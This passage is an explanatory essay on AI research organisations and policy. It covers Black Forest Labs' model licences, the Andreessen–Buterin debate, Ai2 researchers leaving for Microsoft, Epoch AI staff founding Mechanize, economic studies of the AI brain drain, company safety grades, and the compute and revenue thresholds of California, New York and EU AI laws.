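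The terms of use are uneven too. Three of the five models have a non-commercial licence. The two smallest have Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses, and the company expects its small models to be the most widely used on people's own computers. These two did best in the tests, which is a fair reason to worry less about their licence. For a newer small model, the company wrote its own "Kommunity" licence, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026).

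Outsiders know less about FLUX than they knew about Stable Diffusion. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), a university project that rates how open models are, found no training code, research paper or description of the data for FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) describes a proprietary mix that includes purchased, synthetic and user data. For FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs (2026) filled in the European Union's form for summarising training data, ticking the box for more than a billion images and describing them as safety-filtered. The filtering is probably much better than LAION's was, but outsiders could not repeat Thiel's check to find out.

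### Andreessen's money and his essays

Thirty years after he warned Mosaic's users about a risky setting in his own software, Andreessen wrote two essays against slowing AI down. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, he called the fear that AI would decide to kill people a category error, because software isn't alive and has no wants. He thought established companies would use safety rules to shut out competitors, and that open models should spread freely. He accepted that criminals would misuse AI, but said most of what they might do is already illegal. He recommended countering faked videos with cryptographic signatures that show which material is real.

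*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, was harsher. Andreessen named the precautionary principle, the idea that people should prove a technology safe before using it, as an enemy. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder".

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it harms people. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that outdoes people at everything. He also argued that the direction of progress matters as much as its speed, and that societies should deliberately favour technologies that help people defend themselves, because companies pursuing profit would not automatically develop them.

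The evidence from image models supports Buterin more than Andreessen. The signatures Andreessen proposed, which resemble the labels Black Forest Labs attaches to pictures from its own servers, help a viewer judge whether a news photograph is real, but they don't help a woman whose classmates share a fake nude of her, because it harms her even if nobody believes it. Andreessen's point about delay is stronger when applied to the many harmless uses of these models. The evidence from FLUX can't settle their disagreement about AI with goals of its own.

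Nothing suggests that Andreessen Horowitz has pressed Black Forest Labs to follow its own founder's views. In a June 2026 speech to G7 leaders, published as Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), Rombach took a position between the two essayists. He warned against a "climate of fear" around open technology, but he also said that open models can be misused and are hard to withdraw, and he asked governments for evaluation standards and "targeted regulation".

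## Departures from Ai2 and Epoch AI, 2025 to 2026

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, makes its models fully open by publishing their training data and code as well as the models. Black Forest Labs lets people download many of its models but not the data behind them. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014 to do AI research for the common good. In 2026 at least ten of its people went to Microsoft, including several who had led the work on Ai2's Olmo language models. Like NCSA in 1994, Ai2 had public money, well-known software and a team that a richer employer could hire together.

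### The move to Microsoft

Ai2 announced on 12 March 2026 that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was stepping down, and he left the next day. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, he and board chair Bill Hilf had been discussing his departure for about six months. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, left too. Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring both of them, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's work on image and video models.

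In May GeekWire named six more, all researchers: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. It called the group the core of the Olmo effort. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the paper on that version of the model, lists 30 people ahead of the other authors, including all six. Microsoft had therefore hired a fifth of the main authors as well as the project's co-lead. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". The number is small for an institute with about 200 staff, but less so for the Olmo team.

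The ten joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team instead of founding a company. Microsoft had formed the team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, partly to depend less on OpenAI's models. Their closest counterpart from the Mosaic team is Chris Wilson, who left NCSA for Spry, an existing firm. People who join a large company mostly have to work under its existing safety rules, whereas founders can write their own, as Anthropic's did.

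Farhadi had previously co-founded Xnor.ai, an Ai2 spin-out that Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. He worked at Apple before returning to lead the institute in 2023. He, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington, so they did not leave public research altogether. By August Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence team, and he told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency.

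### Why they left

Hilf said that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, for which companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. He told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donors' money.

Ai2 was not short of money by the standards of public research. In August 2025 the NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia awarded it $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, to build open models for science. Each funded about half of the project, which is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Anthropic had raised more than 900 times the whole award by October 2026. The NSF's award for Mosaic came too late to keep Marc Andreessen, but Farhadi left seven months after the OMAI award was made.

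Unnamed people familiar with the situation told GeekWire that a change at Ai2's main funder also played a part. The Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen had provided for before his death, used to give the institute an overall budget each year, and Ai2 could decide how much of it to spend on Olmo. The fund was now asking for proposals and would choose which ones to support. These people expected it to prefer practical uses of AI to open models.

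The change was awkward for a team that trained models, because much of its spending goes on trial and error. In *Open by design* (2026), Ai2 estimated that exploratory work makes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. At that rate, every $1 million spent on the final model comes with about $4.6 million of experiments. Such experiments are hard to justify in a proposal, since nobody knows in advance which will work.

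The fund replied that Ai2's work and mission remained the same and that it was still developing its own strategy. Hilf also said that all of Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded. So the researchers were not leaving because the money had run out, though they may have expected less of it for the work they wanted to do. Company pay may also have mattered. Nathan Lambert, who had organised much of Olmo's later training, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that fear of missing out financially was drawing people who had wanted to be professors into industry.

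### How far a nonprofit can go

Developers often compare models by their number of parameters, or weights. Microsoft uses a mixture-of-experts design, which has a very large number of parameters but activates only some of them for each piece of text. The sizes for Microsoft come from its *MAI Thinking 1*, the page describing its first model in the table, and from 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report on a Microsoft staff meeting.

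| Model | Developer and date | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, largest version | Ai2, November 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Olmicro, largest version | Ai2, November 2026 | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft, June 2026 | 1 trillion | 35 billion |
| MAI-Base-2 | Microsoft, October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion |

The computation needed for one training run is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the amount of text. Trained on the same text, MAI-Base-2 would need about two and a half times as much computation as the largest Olmo 3, although it has almost 90 times as many parameters in total. By this measure Ai2 had come surprisingly close to Microsoft. But Microsoft also needs enough chips to hold 2.8 trillion parameters, and frontier companies can use more text and run many more experiments. Suleyman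 told his staff that OpenAI had used four times as much computing as Microsoft to train the comparable model behind GPT-5.6.

Hilf was probably right, then, that Ai2 could not stay at the frontier, but it could still train useful models well below it. Lambert admitted that Olmo performed far below the frontier, but he thought it was worth building because other researchers could use it to study questions that Ai2 would never have time to answer.

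### What outsiders can check

The norm at stake was full disclosure. Outsiders can test a model's answers with only its weights. If they also have the data, the code and copies saved during training, they can search for the text it learned from, see when it acquired an ability, or change one thing and retrain it.

In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, had used Ai2's data and code to study preference training. In this kind of training, developers show a model examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the general improvements. Without access to those examples, Goodfire could have noticed the unwanted behaviour but not found its source.

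Yuan He, then at Oxford, used Olmo to study training data and found that how often a name appears there affects whether a model treats equivalent facts alike. Ai2 also credits outsiders with using its releases to find reuse of human-written text and gaps in medical knowledge. These accounts come from Ai2, which has an interest in showing that openness works, but its data and code are public, so others can repeat the research.

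Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues at Google (2026) went further in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, training the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 from scratch on Google's own chips and software. Their model matched Ai2's on test text that neither had trained on, which is good evidence that Ai2's instructions left out nothing essential. The work was not an independent safety audit, since Google wanted to test its own equipment and lists the Ai2 team among the post's contributors.

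Full openness is not the same as caution, because Ai2 can't recall its weights, just as CompVis couldn't recall Stable Diffusion. Users can also retrain them for purposes the institute would never approve of. Olmo is less capable than the leading models, which limits both the harm it can do and the value of outside checks. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable models, which outsiders can't inspect in this way.

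### What the former Olmo researchers publish now

Microsoft told GeekWire that the Ai2 group was working on the Superintelligence team's core mission and on post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems after it has learned from a large body of text. The group may therefore have contributed to MAI-Thinking-1, but Microsoft released it less than three months after hiring them, so much of the work must already have been under way.

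In its technical report, Microsoft AI (2026) explains a good deal about how it trained the model, including its training of three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and using tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It also gives test results, including 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, and compares the model with rivals. Outsiders can learn from the method but can't repeat it with the same materials, because Microsoft describes the training text only by type, such as code, academic papers and books. According to *MAI (Microsoft)*, a wiki entry on systems-analysis.ru, most of the company's current MAI models don't have downloadable weights.

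Microsoft AI also published an article in October on its first stage of training. It then released seven commercial models, which *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promoted largely on price. In September it had opened a public consultation, *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), on a code of conduct for its models. Customers can test whether the models follow the code, but when one does not, they can't search its training data to find out why, whereas Goodfire was able to do this with Olmo.

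None of this suggests that the researchers have stopped believing in open science, but their new employer publishes less. Mosaic's safety norms left with its programmers, whereas Ai2 continued to practise full openness after its best-known advocates left, because the commitment belonged to the institute and the NSF and Nvidia were paying for it.

Lambert also left Ai2 in 2026, but not for Microsoft. He did not blame colleagues who went to industry, and wrote that he had nearly gone himself. He worried that society would lose the neutral scientists who used to explain new technologies to it. He thought fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind. He hoped to work on this but was not sure he would manage it that year. Ai2 remains open, but losing people still weakens the norm, because outsiders learn less from a fully open model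 the further it falls behind the models people use.

### What stayed at Ai2

NCSA's web server stalled after its author left, but Olmo had a new research lead within two months. By 7 May, Iz Beltagy, a member of the original team, had returned to Ai2 and was describing plans for new kinds of model. That day Ai2 announced that the first computers for OMAI were running. GeekWire reported that the cluster is near Austin, Texas, and uses Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, had stayed at Ai2. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page lists Hajishirzi as one of the project's other principal investigators, under the University of Washington, though the list may date from before her move.

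Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive, as he had in 2022. In an interview that Ai2 (2026) published on 1 May, he said open models "remain fundamental to what we do". He also prioritized AI for scientific discovery, robots and the environment, which are closer to the practical uses that the Fund for Science and Technology reportedly preferred.

In June, people disputed whether Ai2 would keep training language models from scratch. Adapting another developer's finished model is far cheaper, but outsiders can then inspect the original training only if that developer has published it. The doubts were reasonable after the reports about the funder and the departure of so many people who knew how to train models from scratch.

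By November Ai2 had shown that it would continue training models, at least on a small scale. Its *Introducing Olmicro* announced five new language models on 30 November, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. The smallest took about a day to train on eight chips, and the largest about a week on 128, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours. The largest scored 56.5 on Ai2's set of tests, compared with 56.7 for SmolLM3, a similar open model trained on more than twice as much text. Ai2 released the data, the code and 1,707 copies saved during training, so that researchers can study when each ability appears.

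University groups had asked for models that they could study on modest equipment, so releasing a small model does not necessarily mean that Ai2 is scaling back. But Olmicro does not show whether Ai2 will train another model at least as large as Olmo 3. In October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that it wants to train one. On 1 December, after Olmicro, it released a research agent that searches for sources, described in Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.

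Some of the institute's new money is for applied work. In November Google gave it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into a tool for projecting the climate over the next five to 50 years. Ai2 plans to release the training code for this tool too, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026). Ai2 can therefore stay open when it changes subject, although a climate model will not help researchers find out why a chatbot misbehaves.

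Ai2 does not appear to have named a permanent chief executive. Hilf said in March that the board wanted someone with scientific depth, experience of running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and admitted that the combination was rare. AI Engineer's profile *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, which cites figures from August, still lists Clark as interim chief executive.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

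A year before the departures from Ai2, three people left another nonprofit, Epoch AI, and did found a company. Epoch started in 2022 and measures AI progress by estimating how much computing power and data developers use to train models, and by testing new models on difficult problems. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Epoch had no popular product to lose, and its main asset was that people who disagreed about AI could all trust its figures.

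That trust had already suffered over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch announced in late 2024. Epoch kept the problems secret so that developers could not train their models on the answers, but it then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

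In April 2025 Besiroglu and two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate all work, starting with office jobs. The founders said the market for a successful product would be enormous, since employers pay about $18 trillion a year in wages in the United States and over $60 trillion worldwide. Their investors included Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

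Mechanize planned to sell AI companies simulated workplaces. In one of these, a model might have to repair a faulty program, editing and running the code as an employee would. A separate program then tests and scores the result. Over many attempts, the developer uses the scores to strengthen whatever the model did when it succeeded. These workplaces are much like the tests Epoch built to measure models, but they are meant to improve the models.

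Some of the people who had funded Epoch or relied on its work objected. They had supported it to help the world prepare for powerful AI, and now three of its leading staff were trying to make AI more powerful. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding into such efforts. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute respected what the founders had done at Epoch, but objected to their new goal because he thought automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people.

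The founders replied that their views had been public all along. Their earlier writing supports this, and it shows that they had not pretended to want AI to slow down. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote a paper on whether AI automation could make the economy grow explosively, and Barnett argued against an indefinite pause in AI development. In March 2025, a few weeks before the announcement, Epoch published an article by Erdil and Barnett arguing that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work.

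Their reply is less convincing as an answer to the funders. Donors had paid for an organisation that measures AI, and an employee who says he expects automation to be valuable has not told them that he intends to sell it. Epoch's published data were available to everyone, including AI companies, so Mechanize needed no secrets from the nonprofit. But anyone who had relied on Epoch's forecasts could reasonably ask whether the forecasters were also planning a business that depended on those forecasts. Readers could check the published figures but had to trust Epoch's account of its private tests.

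Mechanize's founders later argued that nobody could prevent full automation, because competition would bring it about whatever any one company did. If so, Mechanize's work can do little harm or good, which makes it harder to defend the company by saying that faster automation would make everyone richer.

Epoch kept its name, its databases and most of its staff, and continued to publish. Mechanize had different customers, so it did not displace Epoch. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mechanize had been working with Anthropic, whose models Epoch tests.

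## Research on departing AI researchers and the legal duties of new companies, 2023 to 2026

Netscape, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs and Mechanize each began when a few people left an organisation. Economists have studied departures on a much larger scale by linking the papers of tens of thousands of AI researchers to their job records. Young researchers who leave universities join large, established companies more often than new ones, so the move from Ai2 to Microsoft was more typical than the founding of Netscape.

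### Who leaves, and for how much

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched scientific papers to US Census data on jobs and pay to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Young academics were the most likely to leave for industry. About 4.4% of those under 40 did so in 2010, and 6.6% in 2021.

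After 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer (the design behind today's language models), young academics moved to established firms at a rate of 3.8% a year, up from 2.6%. The rate for other firms stayed at 2.6%. The economists defined an established firm as one at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018, so part of the increase may only reflect Google being newly counted as an established firm.

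The pay gap between industry and universities is widest at the top. In 2015 dollars, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while their counterparts in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000. These figures leave out unexercised stock options, so the real gap was probably larger, and it has surely grown since. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

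Companies also seem to target the most promising researchers. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave. Schneier and Sanders report that, in the paper's model, a top-cited researcher five years into a career was 100 times more likely to move in the following year than a ten-year veteran with average citations. That ratio compares two extremes, so it is a poor guide to the typical academic.

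### What happens to their research

Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to industry with academics who switched universities, from three years before each move to three years after. By the third year after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the others, and patenting more than six times as much, though few had patented before.

Comparing one set of movers with another is sensible because it controls for whatever makes people change jobs at all, but it doesn't control for why they chose a particular company. Someone who was tired of writing papers and wanted to build products might have published less wherever they went. The two groups followed similar trends before they moved, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

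Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used conference papers and online career profiles to follow 150,000 computer scientists. They compared people who joined one of six big technology firms with people who took tenure-track university posts. Five years later, the first group's publications had fallen by about 57% relative to the second's. The economists estimated that, as a result, about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science go unpublished each year. But the people who joined companies had been increasing their output faster before they moved. The economists acknowledge that if these people were trying to attract an offer, the estimate is too high.

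The economists' best causal evidence concerns why people move to companies. ICLR, a leading AI conference, publishes its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so they could compare first-time authors whose papers had similar ratings but different outcomes. Acceptance raised the chance of joining a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, and it lasted mainly for men, while women became more likely to get tenure-track jobs. Luck plays a large part in borderline decisions, so this comes fairly close to an experiment. Companies do recruit on the strength of public research, but it is less certain whether the company job then causes people to stop publishing.

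Databases, human-computer interaction, security and robotics were among the areas where public research fell most after researchers moved. It fell less in language processing, where companies have the most computing power. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that fewer independent people will check whether robots and software are safe. That is plausible, but a count of conference papers can't show how much unpublished safety work the researchers do inside their companies.

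Jurowetzki and colleagues found that AI researchers' work became less novel and less influential after they moved to companies. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who moved were less likely to write anything that others cited, but more likely to write one of the most highly cited AI papers. These findings could both be true if companies publish a few important papers and keep the rest private.

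Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018, and found that students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. According to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, the effect was strongest for students who enrolled after the professor had gone, which fits the idea that universities pass on knowledge in person. The findings also suggest that universities produce fewer spin-outs when professors leave for industry.

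These studies show that openness, the norm Ai2 cared most about, usually weakens when a researcher changes employer. None of them measures a safety norm or covers testing or withholding a dangerous system.

### What founders take with them

*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) reviewed studies of spin-outs in older industries, including cars, semiconductors and lasers. Companies founded by former employees of a firm in the same industry did better than other new companies, and the best firms produced the most spin-outs.

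Klepper and Thompson looked at why the founders of the most successful of these companies had left their old firms. Of nine leading American car makers that began this way, eight were started after a disagreement. For example, two managers left Olds Motor Works after its owners withdrew support for their four-cylinder car at the last minute. In Klepper and Thompson's model, colleagues start with similar views, and each then learns something different about what the firm should do next. Their views mostly converge as they talk, but the people in charge sometimes can't judge a good idea and give it too little weight. If outsiders can judge the idea and will pay for it, the employee who had it leaves.

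Klepper and Thompson's theory that founders leave after disagreements with their employer fits the Mosaic programmers well, since Jim Clark saw the browser as a business and NCSA's managers did not. It also fits Anthropic's founders, who disagreed with OpenAI about its direction. The evidence is limited because Klepper and Thompson chose successful companies and relied partly on founders' memories, and having an idea ignored is a flattering reason for leaving. The theory predicts that a new company will differ from its parent on whatever the two sides argued about, so it does not predict a general decline in safety. The company will be stricter if its founders thought the parent was reckless and faster if they thought it was slow.

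Practices that nobody argued about may carry over to the new company. The sociologist Damon Phillips studied 50 years of Silicon Valley lawyers leaving one firm to found another. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips 2002) found that the resources and routines they took with them helped the new firm survive and hurt the old one. *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (Phillips 2005) found that the treatment of women carried over too. Founders from firms with a long history of women in senior positions were more likely to promote women themselves, and founders from firms where women had stayed junior were less likely to. The effect was stronger for founders who had held lower-ranked jobs and for new firms that organised their work like the old one.

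If safety norms behave like the promotion habits in Phillips's study of law firms, they will travel with people, provided the parent practised them long enough to make them routine. NCSA had hardly any institutional safety routine to pass on, but its programmers were in the habit of releasing software early and letting users find the faults, and Netscape kept that habit. However, Phillips did not observe which routines the lawyers copied. A law firm's spin-out also does the same work for the same kind of client as its parent, whereas a researcher who leaves a university for a company has a new source of funding. The company can lose its advantage by publishing openly, which does a university little harm.

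### Safety grades and published frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the most recent comparison of company safety practice. A panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The table compares these three with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which ranked seventh.

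| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |

The grades partly reward companies for disclosing what they do, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, but it is hard to accuse its panel of favouritism when the best grade was a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

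The index offers very little data on where companies come from, since only four of the nine are clearly spin-outs. Researchers from other companies started xAI and the French company Mistral, which both received an F overall. Researchers from Tsinghua University started Z.ai in China, which ranked between Meta and xAI. Anthropic came from OpenAI, which was then a company controlled by a nonprofit, so it could count as coming from either a public-interest lab or another company. Google DeepMind could arguably join the public-interest group too, because two of its founders met at University College London. That gives one to three companies from public-interest labs and two or three from other companies. The public-interest group does better, but with so few companies a single reclassification changes the result, and the companies also differ in country, age and wealth.

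Published safety frameworks provide similarly little information. By December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had counted twelve companies that had published one. The list included Cohere, which a former Google researcher co-founded, as well as Anthropic and xAI. It did not include Mistral, or Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two heavily funded companies whose founders had recently left OpenAI.

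Start-ups also publish little research. More than half of the AI companies worth over $1 billion have never led a scientific paper, according to a July 2026 preprint described by Roughly Daily. Many of these companies build products on other developers' models, so the finding is weaker evidence about frontier labs.

### Which laws reach a new company

A company can decline to publish a framework only where the law allows it. Three sets of rules now apply to developers of advanced models, and coverage under each depends partly on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

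California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state and not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. Only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. The law's fines also apply only to large developers.

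New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and amended afterwards, uses the same two thresholds. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold, so any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

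| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | over 10^26 | over 10^26 | over 10^25 for the strictest duties |
| Revenue | over $500 million for full duties | over $500 million | no threshold |
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
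| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Thinking Machines almost certainly had sales far below the $500 million revenue threshold in 2025. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the company that year and it raised $2 billion, according to Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux*, but investment does not count as revenue. Its first product, a service for adapting open models, came out only in October.

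Suppose that the company had then decided to train a model with 10^26 operations, in these steps:

1. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. In a large training run it might manage 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14.
2. Dividing 10^26 by that speed gives 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
3. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, which is 7% of the money the company had raised.

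Thinking Machines could therefore have afforded such a model many times over. In California it would have been a frontier developer with lighter duties, and would not have had to publish a safety framework or faced fines. Even if its revenue passed $500 million in 2027, the full duties would not begin until 2028. In the EU, a model costing a tenth as much, about $14 million, would have crossed the threshold for systemic risk, and the company would have had to meet the strictest duties as soon as it offered the model there.

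The bill New York's legislature originally passed used a spending threshold instead of a revenue threshold. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so this run alone would have brought the company under it. Lawmakers use revenue thresholds to spare small companies, which works when a company grows slowly from its sales but works badly for AI spin-outs, which get their money before they have customers. Netscape, too, had most of the web's users before it had much revenue.

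The European rules also have a gap, because they apply only to models that a developer puts on the market. Safe Superintelligence has said it will not sell a product until it has built a safe superintelligence. Until then, it can train a very powerful model and use it internally without earning revenue in America or selling anything in Europe.

### Proposals and their problems

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), law professors Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen propose that company law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Investors usually demand board seats, and the unusual structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have created conflicts of interest. The requirement would at least make every company name the directors responsible for safety.

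One objection is that a committee works only if people obey it. OpenAI's board had the authority to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave. The founders and investors would also choose the directors on a start-up's committee. Delaware's terms for OpenAI address this second problem by placing the committee in the nonprofit, but most spin-outs don't have that option. A founder could also avoid the rule by incorporating in a state without it, because American company law is state law.

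A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* puts more trust in the staff. He argues that skilled researchers are so scarce that companies have to listen to them, so they should press for a board seat or a works council, a body of employees that management must consult. Employees can spot problems before their managers do. But OpenAI's staff used their bargaining power to bring Altman back, and Fan and Nguyen note that those who signed the letter for his return rejected claims that the company was moving too fast for safety. Staff who own shares also have a financial reason to want a model released.

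Strict liability, in which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, would not need a threshold. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that the rule might not work, could hold back open-source developers, and might lead AI companies to compete with their own customers. A young company that has spent its money on chips may also have nothing left to pay with.

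Public funders could act earlier by attaching safety conditions to their grants, such as requiring a lab to have a second person check each release or to publish its tests. Either condition would have improved NCSA's handling of Mosaic. But a grant binds the institution that accepts it, not the people who later leave. Funders could also ask universities to put safety terms in their licences, since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 has generally allowed American universities to own and license inventions from federally funded work. Those terms would bind only companies that needed a licence, and Netscape did not need one because it rewrote the browser.

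Universities could also tighten the rules on leave. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead Google's cloud AI work, and three of the Ai2 group kept their professorships while working for Microsoft. A university could require professors on leave to disclose their company's interests, keep supervising students and return within a fixed time. This would preserve some contact with public research, which the evidence from Gofman and Jin suggests is important. But strict rules might persuade people to resign instead. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of movers were still in industry within five years, and the students and postdocs whom companies recruit most eagerly have no permanent post to take leave from.

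The remaining proposal is to make public research more attractive, mainly with shared computing. Stanford HAI's *Universities must reclaim AI research for the public good* argues that universities lack the computers, data and engineers to train the people who will build large models. Schneier and Sanders point to Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built and released with its data and development process. Schneier and Sanders would also raise pay for students and postdocs, restrain it for star professors, and reward academics who maintain public software.

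Their own figures show the limits of this. They cite research finding that companies can pay scientists about 20% less if they let them publish, but for the best-paid 1% of AI researchers, industry pay in 2021 was five times academic pay. Public computing won't close the gap in computing power either, since Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, more than 12,000 times what Ai2's joint award from the NSF and Nvidia provides in a year. Apertus was meant to give public administrations a model they can inspect, not to compete at that level. A public lab can provide such a model without keeping its most sought-after researchers.
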